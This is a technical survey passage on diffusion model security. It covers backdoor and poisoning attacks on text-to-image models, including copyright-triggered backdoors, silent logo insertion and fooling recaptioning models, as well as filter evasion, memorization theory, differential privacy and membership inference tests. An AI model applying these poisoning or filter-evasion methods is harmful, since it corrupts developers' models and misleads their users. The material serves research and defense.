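A developer may try to avoid copyright claims by removing protected pictures from the training data. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that gets around this precaution. In the paper's scenario, a copyright owner wants a model to reproduce a picture it never trained on, so that the owner can sue the developer.

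The attack uses a multimodal language model to divide the picture into about five visual elements and describe each in a phrase. A segmentation model cuts the elements out. A language model then writes new captions that each include one of the phrases, and an inpainting model paints a new scene around the matching element. For example, a character's hat might appear in a picture of a market stall and its coat in a picture of a cloakroom. The program redoes any image that looks too much like the original. After training, a prompt that combines all the phrases makes the model put the elements back together. The attacker plants this backdoor using only ordinary images with accurate captions.

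Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the poisoned data and counted a generated picture as a copy if its similarity to the original exceeded 0.5 on SSCD, a copy-detection measure. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, 33 percent of the outputs were copies for Pokémon targets and 48 percent for targets from the image generator Midjourney. They also varied the numbers of poisoned and clean images separately. Here are their results for the Midjourney targets, sorted by the poisoned share.

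| Poisoned images | Clean images | Poisoned share | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

Even the 1.1 percent success rate may be enough for the imagined lawsuit, since the copyright owner can generate a hundred pictures and keep any that infringe. But the success rate falls quickly as more clean data is added, and 60,000 images is still a tiny training set.

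The title's claim about stronger models is based on tests of five versions of Stable Diffusion. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, the proportion of copies for the Midjourney targets rose from 18 percent with version 1.1 to 33, 45 and 48 percent with versions 1.2 to 1.4, then fell to 45 percent with version 1.5. Wang and colleagues argue that better models are better at combining several elements in one picture, which the attack requires. This is plausible, and they cite other work that rates version 1.5 slightly below 1.4 at combining elements. But the five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained, so the trend may not extend to larger or newer models.

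### Logos without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) aimed to make a model add a company's logo to its pictures unprompted. They started from a known flaw of personalization: a model learns whatever recurs in its training images, even if the captions never mention it. When they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all included the same toy, the model added the toy to a campfire scene.

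One program inserts a logo into existing pictures. It first trains SDXL to generate the logo, then edits a picture several times with SDEdit, using little noise and a prompt that asks for the logo. The logo probably emerges in a natural place, such as the side of a mug. The program then repaints only that area of the original picture and sharpens the details. The captions stay the same. People and GPT-4o rarely flagged the results as manipulated.

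The attack requires a large share of the training data to be poisoned. After fine-tuning on 3,000 Midjourney pictures, SDXL added the logo to 45 percent of its outputs when all the training pictures contained it, 26 percent when half did and 11 percent when a quarter did. An attacker is unlikely to reach such shares by scattering images over the web, so Jang and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads a whole dataset to a sharing site and someone downloads it for fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues' attack with faint logos requires more access, because the attacker distributes a poisoned model.

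The requirement is so high because of concept sparsity, meaning that each concept appears in only a small share of the training data. A logo that should appear for every prompt has to outweigh the clean images in the entire dataset. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the data was enough for it to appear in 49 percent of the outputs for "backpack".

### Deceiving the captioner

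Many developers now replace the captions they find on the web with generated ones. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They found that since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model with documented training data has used captions written by a vision-language model, and that all developers except OpenAI and Google used a public one. Recaptioning defeats the simplest poison, a false caption, by replacing it with a correct one. Nightshade still works after recaptioning because its captions are already correct.

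Wu and colleagues attacked the captioner. To make a model produce statues when someone asks for a cat, the attacker perturbs a picture of a statue until the captioner's image encoder gives it features like those of a cat picture. The captioner then writes a detailed caption about a cat, so the developer's own software creates the mismatched pair. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this worked on 71 to 93 percent of the images, depending on the captioner and the dataset.

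They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, counting a generated picture as a failure if a classifier didn't recognize the requested concept. The failure rate was 9 percent for a clean model, 58 percent with 25 mislabeled images per concept, 82 percent with 50, and 95 percent with 125. With 125 images per concept, SDXL failed 94 percent of the time and FLUX 99 percent. The same set of images could poison models with such different designs because the perturbation doesn't have to affect the generator.

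These rates come from conditions that favored the attack. Wu and colleagues poisoned 25 concepts at once, so at the highest dose a quarter of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and they used only images that had already fooled the captioner. In a more demanding test, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5 percent of them poisoned (500 per concept). The model failed 97 percent of the time, but they trained only one because of the cost.

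Perturbations made for one captioner almost never fooled another. Perturbations optimized against eight public image encoders at once transferred much better, fooling Microsoft's commercial captioner 42 percent of the time and Google's 45 percent. An attacker can also pay for a few captions, see which images fool the captioner and publish only those. Models fine-tuned on these preselected images failed 82 percent of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73 percent with Google's. The captioners were live services, but the researchers again trained the models in the laboratory. When they warned Microsoft, the company replied that the work had no security impact.

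Other captioning attacks might serve the same purpose. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of an image's 577 patches with a universal pattern and got captioning models to produce a chosen caption 94 to 96 percent of the time. Using one pattern on every image would save an attacker computation, but the repetition might make the poison easier to find.

### Whether the number or the share matters

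Larger datasets are safer if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports the view that success depends on the number for language models. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

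*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found something similar in poisoning attacks on CLIP. Success peaked at about 35 poisoned examples per target image. When the dataset grew with the poisoned share unchanged, success rose quickly and then leveled off, which suggests that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

SilentBadDiffusion fits the first view. In the table above, 59 poisoned images among 10,000 clean ones did better than 118 among 30,000. One possible reason is that its triggers are ordinary phrases, so a larger clean dataset contains more pictures that match them and teach the model something else. The language models' trigger may not have appeared in clean data in this way. Training time could also matter, because if a developer fine-tunes for a fixed number of steps, the model sees each poisoned image less often in a larger dataset.

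A better test for image generators would be to train models of several sizes from scratch, using the same poisoned images and increasing amounts of clean data. Most experiments so far can't settle the question because attacks on text-to-image models mostly target fine-tuning, as *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes.

### Filtering the data

Wu and colleagues tested four filters on their mislabeled images, setting each to discard 5 percent of the clean images.

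| What the filter checks | Poisoned images removed |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| The diffusion model's training loss | 45% |
| Match between image and caption | 100% |

The last filter uses CLIP to compare each image with its caption, so it should remove a picture of a statue captioned as a cat. But CLIP's image encoder has the same weakness as the captioner's. When Wu and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss to raise the CLIP match, the filter removed only 6 percent of the images. It removed 13 percent of the images made against eight encoders, even though those images weren't designed to evade it. All eight encoders were CLIP-style, so they probably resemble the one in the filter.

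Compressing images as JPEGs before captioning them prevented all the mislabeling at first, but an attack that anticipated the compression succeeded 89 percent of the time. Purifying the images with a diffusion model reduced the success rate of this stronger attack to 1.7 percent. However, it also blurred the clean images so much that their captions got worse, and a developer who applied the usual quality threshold would have to discard over a quarter of the data. Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics processor.

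Developers can also have several captioners describe each image and choose one caption at random, with better-matching captions more likely to be chosen. With three captioners and the most random setting, mislabeling fell to 38 percent, but the fine-tuned model still failed 60 percent of the time.

When poisoned images have correct captions, a filter has to detect the perturbation itself. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found that Nightshade's changes follow the picture's dominant lines and textures and have a regular structure, which makes them detectable even though people barely notice them. Applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other made the images easier to detect. They also describe LightShed, a tool that trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the perturbation from the image, flags images in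 which it finds one and subtracts it.

That method wouldn't help against Silent Branding, whose images contain visible logos in plausible places. Each picture looks normal and matches its caption, and the only sign of poisoning is that the same logo recurs across pictures. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could detect this repetition when given several pictures together, and that once it had found the logo in one picture, it also recognized it in later ones. They left the cost of doing this for a large dataset as an open problem.

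## What theory predicts about memorization

A model can reveal its training data even if nobody has tampered with it. Theory predicts that a perfectly trained diffusion model would produce only copies of its training images. Real models mostly produce new images, so much of the theory is about how training falls short of perfection.

### The best denoiser for a finite dataset

Suppose the training images are $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$ and the denoiser receives a noisy image $x_t$. If $x_t$ came from training image $i$, the noise in it must be

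$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(i)}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}.$$

As before, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the noise over all the images that could have produced $x_t$. Training draws each image equally often, so the weight $w_i$ of image $i$ depends only on how likely that image is to turn into $x_t$:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t,t)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,\hat x}{\sqrt{1-a_t}},\qquad \hat x=\sum_i w_i\,x^{(i)},\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^{(i)}\|^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

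The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, so the denoiser's implied guess at the clean image, $\hat x$, is an average of training images, with weights that fall off exponentially with squared distance. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) and *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) both derive this result.

Take a training set of just two numbers, −1 and 1. The average simplifies to

$$\hat x=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{a_t}\,x_t}{1-a_t}\right).$$

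Suppose the noisy value is 0.1, which is only slightly closer to 1 than to −1. At high noise, with $a_t=0.01$, the weights are 49.5 percent for −1 and 50.5 percent for 1, so $\hat x$ is 0.01, almost halfway between them. At low noise, with $a_t=0.99$, the point 1 gets about 440 million times the weight of −1, and $\hat x$ is 1 to eight decimal places.

If we put $\epsilon^*$ into the sampler's formula, the final step outputs exactly $\hat x$. The noise is low at that step, with $1-a_t = 0.0001$ in the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues. A training image whose squared distance from the noisy image is 0.01 smaller than another's therefore gets $e^{50}$ times the weight in $\hat x$. In practice the output is a single training image, and the random starting noise only determines which one.

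This argument uses only the noise-prediction loss, so memorization is a weakness of diffusion itself, unlike the image-encoder weaknesses that some perturbations exploit. In a latent diffusion model, the same formula applies to the latent codes of the training images.

### Where trained networks depart from the formula

Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a widely used pixel-space design, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and used it to generate 10,000 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that test, the model produced no copies.

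They give two reasons why a network may miss the optimum. It may be unable to represent the formula, or training may get stuck before reaching it. They also note that an image classifier with under 25 million parameters can almost memorize a dataset of 1.28 million labeled photographs, while EDM, with about 56 million, can't memorize 50,000 small pictures. The classifier's task is easier because it only has to output one label per photograph, whereas a diffusion model must reproduce 3,072 pixel values to copy a picture.

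Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, located the denoising steps where a trained network departs from the formula. They replaced a trained CIFAR-10 network with the formula for one stretch of steps at a time, kept all the random noise the same, and measured how far the finished image moved in CLIP's feature space. For comparison, they kept the network and redrew the noise in that stretch.

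| Noise level in the stretch | Change from using the formula | Change from redrawing the noise |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.010 | 0.092 |
| Middle | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| Low | 0.113 | 0.069 |
| Lowest | 0.215 | 0.024 |

The network behaves much like the formula when the formula averages over many images, but differs from it at low noise, where the formula singles out one image.

### How long memorization takes

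Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training time explains much of this gap. They trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grayscale pixels. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 faces, measured the FID and counted copies by the same one-third rule.

With a network of 4 million parameters, the FID reached its best value after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, so they appeared later in proportion to the dataset's size. With 1,024 training faces, the model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but at 1.62 million steps 47 percent of its faces were copies. By these figures, the best FID and the first copies would coincide at roughly 330 images, and with a larger dataset there is a period when the model is already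 good and hasn't started copying.

Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on datasets of 128 to 512 faces, using every image at every step so that dataset size didn't change how often the model saw each one. Memorization still took longer in proportion to the number of images.

Their theoretical model shows where the two times come from. It is a two-layer network,

$$s_A(x)=\frac{A}{\sqrt p}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

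that estimates the score at one fixed noise level. The weights $W$ are random and stay frozen, and only $A$ learns, starting from zero. The activation $\sigma$ is an odd function such as tanh. The data are Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, and the analysis lets $d$, the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $p$ all go to infinity in fixed proportion.

Because the network is linear in $A$, gradient descent has an exact solution. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks with training time $\tau$ as

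$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(1-a_t)\,d}{p}\,\lambda\,\tau\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between the features. When $p$ is much larger than $n$, and $n$ much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups. The large ones, of order $p/d$, describe the data distribution as a whole and don't depend on $n$, so the network learns that part in a fixed time. The small ones describe the particular training examples. The smallest of them is roughly proportional to $p/n$, so $p$ cancels and the time to memorize grows in proportion to $n$.

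Gaussian data contain no objects or textures, so the model explains the mechanism but does not predict how long a real generator takes to memorize. The face experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, while most developers use the Adam optimizer. On eight-dimensional artificial data, Adam produced the same two phases in far fewer steps.

The loss on unseen faces began to rise before copies appeared, which gives a developer some warning. FID is a poor warning sign, because Gu and colleagues found nearly the best possible FIDs in models that copy much of their training set.

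### Capacity, labels and duplicates

Gu and colleagues measured a model's capacity to memorize as the largest training set for which at least 90 percent of its outputs are copies of training images. Their basic CIFAR-10 model reached about 1,000 images. Widening the network to 219 million parameters raised this to about 5,000, while a deep, narrow network with 138 million stayed below 2,000. Shrinking the images to 8 by 8 pixels raised the basic model's capacity to about 8,000. Bonnaire and colleagues also found that wider networks memorize sooner, but they learn to produce good faces sooner by the same factor.

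Labels had a stronger effect. When the denoiser receives a label, the best $\hat x$ averages only over training images with that label. If every image has its own label, the best $\hat x$ is the image itself at every noise level. Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a unique label, and more than 65 percent of the trained model's outputs were copies, compared with none for the model without labels. Ten random labels caused about as much copying as the ten real categories, so dividing up the dataset matters more than the information in the labels.

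Captions divide up a dataset in a similar way. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's entire denoiser on 400 photographs. When every caption was "a picture", 22 percent of the outputs were copies, compared with 47 percent when the captions also named the object. With 2,000 photographs, both figures were below 0.3 percent. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters led to much less copying. Even with the largest adapters and 400 photographs, 0.8 percent of outputs were copies when the captions were identical and 8.8 percent when they named the object.

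The formula also predicts that duplicated images are generated more often, because an image that occurs $k$ times in the training set has $k$ times the weight in the average. In the two-number example, suppose the training set contains ten copies of 1 and one of −1. At high noise, a noisy value of 0.1 then gives an $\hat x$ of 0.82 instead of 0.01, so sampling moves toward 1 from the start. With a perfect denoiser, sampling would generate 1 ten times as often as −1.

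Gu and colleagues didn't vary duplication, though they cite earlier experiments in which it contributed significantly to memorization. Their test for copies would also miss many copies of duplicated images. If a training image has an exact duplicate, a generated copy is equally distant from its nearest and second-nearest training images, so the test doesn't count even a close copy.

### Common images before outliers

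A perfect denoiser would reproduce every unduplicated image equally often, so the formula doesn't predict which images a real model memorizes first. The obvious guess is outliers, because once a model has learned the general pattern, rare examples account for most of the remaining loss. Classifiers do tend to memorize such examples late in training.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. Their main experiment used strings of 16 symbols from an artificial grammar. Each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols in one of four ways, and this repeats over four levels, allowing about 6.4 billion strings. At one level they made some expansions much more common than others, so each string had a known probability. They trained diffusion models for discrete symbols on 20,000 distinct strings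 and recorded when each one first appeared among 100,000 generated strings.

On average, more probable training strings appeared earlier. Chance explains little of this, because a model that had learned the grammar perfectly and memorized nothing would produce at most about five training strings in each sample of 100,000. Datasets with more rare strings took longer to memorize, especially when the variation was at the higher levels of the grammar.

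The same pattern held for 10,000 CelebA faces, where Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how common each face was from 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as baldness. Those attributes are a crude measure, since a face with common attributes can still have an unusual background. But the result means removing duplicates doesn't protect everyone equally, because a unique image can still consist of common parts.

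Models also copied parts before they copied whole strings. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared the share $c$ of generated fragments that occur in the training set with the share $f$ that would occur there by chance:

$$\lambda=\frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

If the training set contains 20 percent of all valid fragments and 60 percent of the generated fragments are among them, $\lambda$ is 0.5. This measure rose before any complete copies appeared, so a search for whole copies would have missed the early increase. It rose first for the most common fragments.

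Outliers may still be more exposed to membership tests, even if the model rarely generates them. Do and Alabi's analysis implies that a training image with no close neighbors is easy to detect, because the weights concentrate on it and the denoiser reconstructs it unusually well. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured only when examples appeared in the output, so it would help to measure both kinds of exposure on the same model.

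### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset with one more image. A randomized training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta,$$

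and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. (This $\varepsilon$ is a privacy budget and has nothing to do with the noise $\epsilon$.)

Now let $S$ be all the models for which some membership test would flag the extra image. The probability on the left is the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. So, as Do and Alabi show,

$$\text{true positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false positive rate}+\delta .$$

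With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false positive rate of 1 percent, no test can identify more than about 2.7 percent of the training images, plus $\delta$, which is usually tiny. The bound covers every possible attack, but it weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. With $\varepsilon=4$ the limit is 55 percent, and with $\varepsilon=10$ the formula gives more than 100 percent, which rules out nothing. The guarantee applies to each image separately, so a person with many photographs in the dataset has less protection.

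The standard way to train privately is DP-SGD. It shortens each image's gradient to at most a length $C$, so that no image can pull too hard, and then adds Gaussian noise $z$ to the sum over a batch of $B$ images:

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \text{clip}(\nabla L_i,\,C)+\sigma C z\right)$$

In a diffusion model, the gradient for one image also depends on the random noise in the noise-prediction loss. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes averaging over several noise samples for the same image as a remedy.

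In practice, DP-SGD can protect better than the bound guarantees. Do and Alabi trained a model on 1,000 CelebA faces and tried five membership tests. Without differential privacy, the best test identified 22.4 percent of the training faces at a false positive rate of 1 percent. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1, 4 or 10, no test identified more than 1.8 percent. A stronger test might do better at $\varepsilon=10$, where the bound allows a much higher detection rate.

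*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) argues from theory that, under differential privacy, GANs resist membership tests better than diffusion models do. Its experiments used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Cheng and colleagues studied how much privacy is lost during sampling rather than training. They sampled from a modified version of the optimal-denoiser formula that limits each training image's contribution, and counted the noise the sampler already adds as privacy protection. The privacy loss per step rises steeply as the noise falls, so they propose switching to a network trained on public data for the last steps. Their guarantee doesn't cover a network trained on the private images, because nobody can yet calculate how much one image changes such a network's output.

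### The image quality of private models

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (Hu and Pang, 2023) concluded that DP-SGD weakened its attacks but sacrificed too much image quality. Quality has since improved. *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FETA-Pro, which starts with simple features that use little of the privacy budget. The diffusion model trains first on noisy averages of many images, then on pictures that a small GAN-style generator makes to match the data's frequency statistics, and finally on the real images with DP-SGD. The table shows FIDs without public training data. Camelyon contains medical images.

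| Dataset | DP-SGD alone, $\varepsilon=1$ | FETA-Pro, $\varepsilon=1$ | DP-SGD alone, $\varepsilon=10$ | FETA-Pro, $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36.1 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| CelebA | 153.9 | 48.0 | 28.8 | 20.0 |
| Camelyon | 111.9 | 31.0 | 29.2 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 206.4 | 120.4 | 110.1 | 69.0 |

Differentially private image generation still works poorly on CIFAR-10, whose images are varied. A classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 images that FETA-Pro generated at $\varepsilon=10$ was right only 47 percent of the time. Without privacy, Ho and colleagues reached an FID of 3.17 on the same dataset, although with a much larger network.

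Developers can also start from a public model. *DP-SAPF* (2026) fine-tunes versions of Stable Diffusion on private images at their original resolution. Gong and colleagues warn that such methods do badly when no public data resemble the private data. *DPImageBench* (2025), which compares many private methods, finds that high-resolution images are still difficult.

A weaker privacy guarantee can preserve much more image quality. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats blurred versions of the training images as public and protects only the remaining detail. On 3 million bedroom photographs with $\varepsilon=0.5$, this method produced sharp images with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy. Ordinary private training with the same $\varepsilon$ produced images with severely distorted colors.

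### Testing the predictions on released models

The formula predicts that training images stand out most when the noise is low. Anyone who can query a released denoiser and knows some of its training images can test this. Hu and Pang found this pattern in four kinds of diffusion model they trained on 1,000 faces, and their attacks weakened as the training set grew.

Do and Alabi found that the training images of Guided Diffusion, a released model with about 550 million parameters, were easiest to identify at the least noisy steps. Their models with about 35 million parameters did not show this pattern, perhaps because a larger network can get closer to the formula. However, the comparison images for Guided Diffusion came from a separate collection, ImageNetV2, so differences between the training and comparison photographs may explain part of the result.

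If a released model's training set is public, researchers can check whether the model reproduces duplicated images more often than others. The predictions about timing are harder to check because doing so requires copies of the model saved throughout training, preferably for several models trained on different amounts of data. The figure of 300 steps per image comes from small grayscale faces and shouldn't be applied to a text-to-image model. The evidence that common images come first comes only from artificial strings and CelebA faces.

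The differential privacy bound holds for any images and any network, large or small. An outsider can disprove a developer's privacy claim by finding a test that reliably exceeds the bound, but failing to find one doesn't confirm the claim.

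## Tests for whether an example was in the training set

A membership test scores an image and flags it as a training example if the score passes a threshold. Below, "detection rate" means the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, so random guessing has a detection rate of 1 percent.

A test should be evaluated on training images and on images from the same source that weren't used in training. If the sources differ, the test can score well by telling them apart, even if the model has memorized nothing. Several well-known results have this flaw.

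### Tests on GANs

A GAN's discriminator practices on the training images, so it may rate them as real more confidently than it rates other photographs. LOGAN, an early attack on GANs, uses this confidence as its membership score. GAN-Leaks uses the generator instead and looks for the closest image it can produce:

$$\text{distance}(x)=\min_z\|G(z)-x\|$$

An attacker who sees only a model's output images can collect many of them and measure the distance from $x$ to the nearest one. A small distance suggests that $x$ was in the training set.

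Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, trained a GAN and a diffusion model on 12,000 images each. LOGAN, which used the GAN's discriminator, had a detection rate of 6.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 percent on CelebA faces. A test based on the diffusion model's loss had rates of 1.5 and 2.9 percent. GAN-Leaks, which used only generated images, performed close to chance on both kinds of model. The researchers concluded that diffusion models resist membership tests at least as well as GANs, but their diffusion model was more vulnerable than their GAN when both were trained on 6,000 faces or fewer.

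Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models*, reached the opposite conclusion, that training images are easier to detect in diffusion models than in GANs. They ran the version of GAN-Leaks that needs only generated images on four generators trained on 5,000 faces. The detection rate was 5.1 and 6.1 percent for two diffusion models, 4.0 percent for one GAN and 1.0 percent for another, StyleGAN. They argue that this is because a diffusion model trains directly on reconstructing each image, while a GAN's generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator. That is plausible, but most of the gap comes from StyleGAN. The comparison also depends on what the developer publishes. A developer can block LOGAN by keeping the discriminator private, since it isn't needed to generate images.

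### The denoiser's loss

The simplest test for a diffusion model adds noise to the image and measures the denoiser's error, which should be lower for images in the training set. The attacker has to choose the noise level. Matsumoto and colleagues tried every 25th step under two noise schedules and got the best results at step 350 under one and step 200 under the other, with $a_t$ about 0.7 in both cases. Averaging the error over all steps worked less well, with an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.64 on faces.

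The theory helps explain why a middle step works best. An ideal denoiser singles out individual images only at low noise, but that is also where trained networks differ most from the ideal one.

Zhu and colleagues combined many steps. They noised an image, asked the model for its estimate $\hat x_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the clean image at each step, and measured

$$\|\hat x_\theta(x_t,t)-x_0\|^2 .$$

They then discarded the noisiest quarter of the steps, where the error is large for any image, and took the median error of the rest. This test requires the model's intermediate outputs but not its weights. The detection rate fell steeply as the training set grew.

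| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 41.6% | 51.1% |
| 30,000 | 10.1% | 34.1% |
| 40,000 | 4.5% | 6.1% |

An attacker who can't see intermediate outputs can train another diffusion model on pictures the target generates and test that copy instead. The copy reproduces some of what the target memorized. With 5,000 training faces and a copy whose design differed from the target's, this test had a detection rate of 7.3 percent.

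### Tests derived from reconstruction

The loss depends on the random noise drawn for the test as well as on the image, which blurs the difference between training and outside images. PIA replaces the random draw with the denoiser's own prediction for the clean image, $\epsilon_0=\epsilon_\theta(x,0)$. It mixes $\epsilon_0$ into the image and checks whether the denoiser predicts the same noise again:

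$$\|\epsilon_0-\epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_0,\;t)\|$$

SecMI moves the image one step toward noise and one step back, then measures how far it has shifted. SimA, a simpler test, gives the denoiser the image with no noise added and measures the length of the noise it predicts.

By the optimal-denoiser formula, the ideal prediction for the input $g=\sqrt{a_t}\,x$ is proportional to the difference between $x$ and a weighted average of training images. At low noise, that difference is nearly zero if $x$ is a training image without close neighbors.

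Do and Alabi noticed that this signal can fail. Suppose the training set is again −1 and 1 and the attacker tests 0. The average is exactly 0, so the denoiser predicts no noise, and 0 looks like a perfect match even though it was never in the training set. Their test, DIME, also measures how far the contributing training images lie from one another. Let $Y$ be a training image, scaled by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and drawn with the probability that the ideal denoiser gives it. Then

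$$\mathbb{E}\|Y-g\|^2=\|\mathbb{E}[Y]-g\|^2+\text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(Y).$$

The first term is SimA's signal, squared and rescaled. Do and Alabi call the second term crowding. In the example it is about 1, which shows that 0 was not in the training set.

Nobody outside the company can see which training images contribute, but their spread affects how the denoiser reacts to small changes. Differentiating the weighted average gives

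$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\partial g}=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y)}{1-a_t}.$$

If the images that contribute to the average lie far apart, a small change to the input moves the average a long way. DIME therefore adds faint random patterns to the image and measures how much the prediction changes along each one. It computes both terms from the same queries. It uses images already known to be in or out of the training set to choose the noise level, the size of the patterns and the weight of each term.

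Do and Alabi ran DIME and the older tests on the same models. A query here is one pass through the denoiser, on an input and at a step that the attacker chooses.

| Test | Queries | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 6.6% | 52.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| PIA | 2 | 14.2% | 70.5% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| SecMI | about 12 | 10.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| SimA | 1 | 14.1% | 62.7% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
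| SimA, averaged | 30 | 16.1% | 79.8% | 12.9% | 1.9% |
| DIME | 2 | 30.9% | 86.2% | 11.6% | 14.3% |
| DIME | 31 | 50.8% | 98.0% | 18.8% | 15.3% |

The STL-10 model was trained on only 10,000 images, compared with 25,000 for CIFAR-10 and 30,000 for CelebA, which probably explains why every test did so well on it. The ImageNet results are less reliable. The percentages are all multiples of 1/1,500, which suggests that 1,500 training images were tested. If the number of outside images was the same, about 15 of them determined the threshold. Averaged SimA scored 9.3 percent on ImageNet with 10 queries but 1.9 percent with 30, although more queries should help. The outside images also came from a separate collection.

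### Gradients, captions and reference models

An attacker who has the model's weights can use much more than a single loss value. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient of the training loss, which shows how the weights would change if the model trained on the image again. Two images with the same loss can have different gradients. A full gradient has more than 100 million entries, so Pang and colleagues kept only its length in each layer. They trained a classifier on these lengths from shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target and whose training images are therefore known. A faster version of the attack averages the loss over ten evenly spaced steps and computes one gradient.

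On a CIFAR-10 model, the attack had a detection rate of 99.7 percent. It still found 82.9 percent of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A classifier given the losses instead of the gradients had a detection rate of 13.8 percent, so most of the improvement came from the gradients. The target model was easy to attack, though, because it had trained on just 8,000 images and gone through them 400 times.

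Loss tests have a further weakness, which is that some pictures are easier to denoise than others. Suppose a photograph of a clear sky has a loss of 0.010 in models that never saw it and 0.009 in models that did, while for a cluttered street the losses are 0.050 and 0.040. A threshold of 0.02 would always flag the sky and never the street. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, solves this with reference models. The attacker trains many models on random subsets of similar data, then fits one bell curve to the image's losses in models that trained on it and another to its losses in the rest. For a new model with loss $\ell$, the score is

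$$\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{image in training set})}{p(\ell\mid\text{image not in training set})}.$$

The main LiRA experiment on diffusion models used 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues report that LiRA's detection rate was 5 percent after 200 passes through the data and 99 percent after 4,080. When they ran LiRA with the same number of shadow models and passes as their own attack, its detection rate was only 1.5 percent. Training a set of shadow models is practical for small images but would be very expensive for a model like Stable Diffusion.

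In the 16-model experiment, the training images that were easiest to identify looked unlike the rest of CIFAR-10. Unusual images therefore seem more vulnerable to membership tests, even though models tend to reproduce common images first. The hardest images to identify all had duplicates, because a model that never trained on one copy may well have trained on the other.

For text-to-image models, CLiD compares the loss with an empty prompt to the loss with the image's caption $c$:

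$$L(x,\varnothing)-L(x,c)$$

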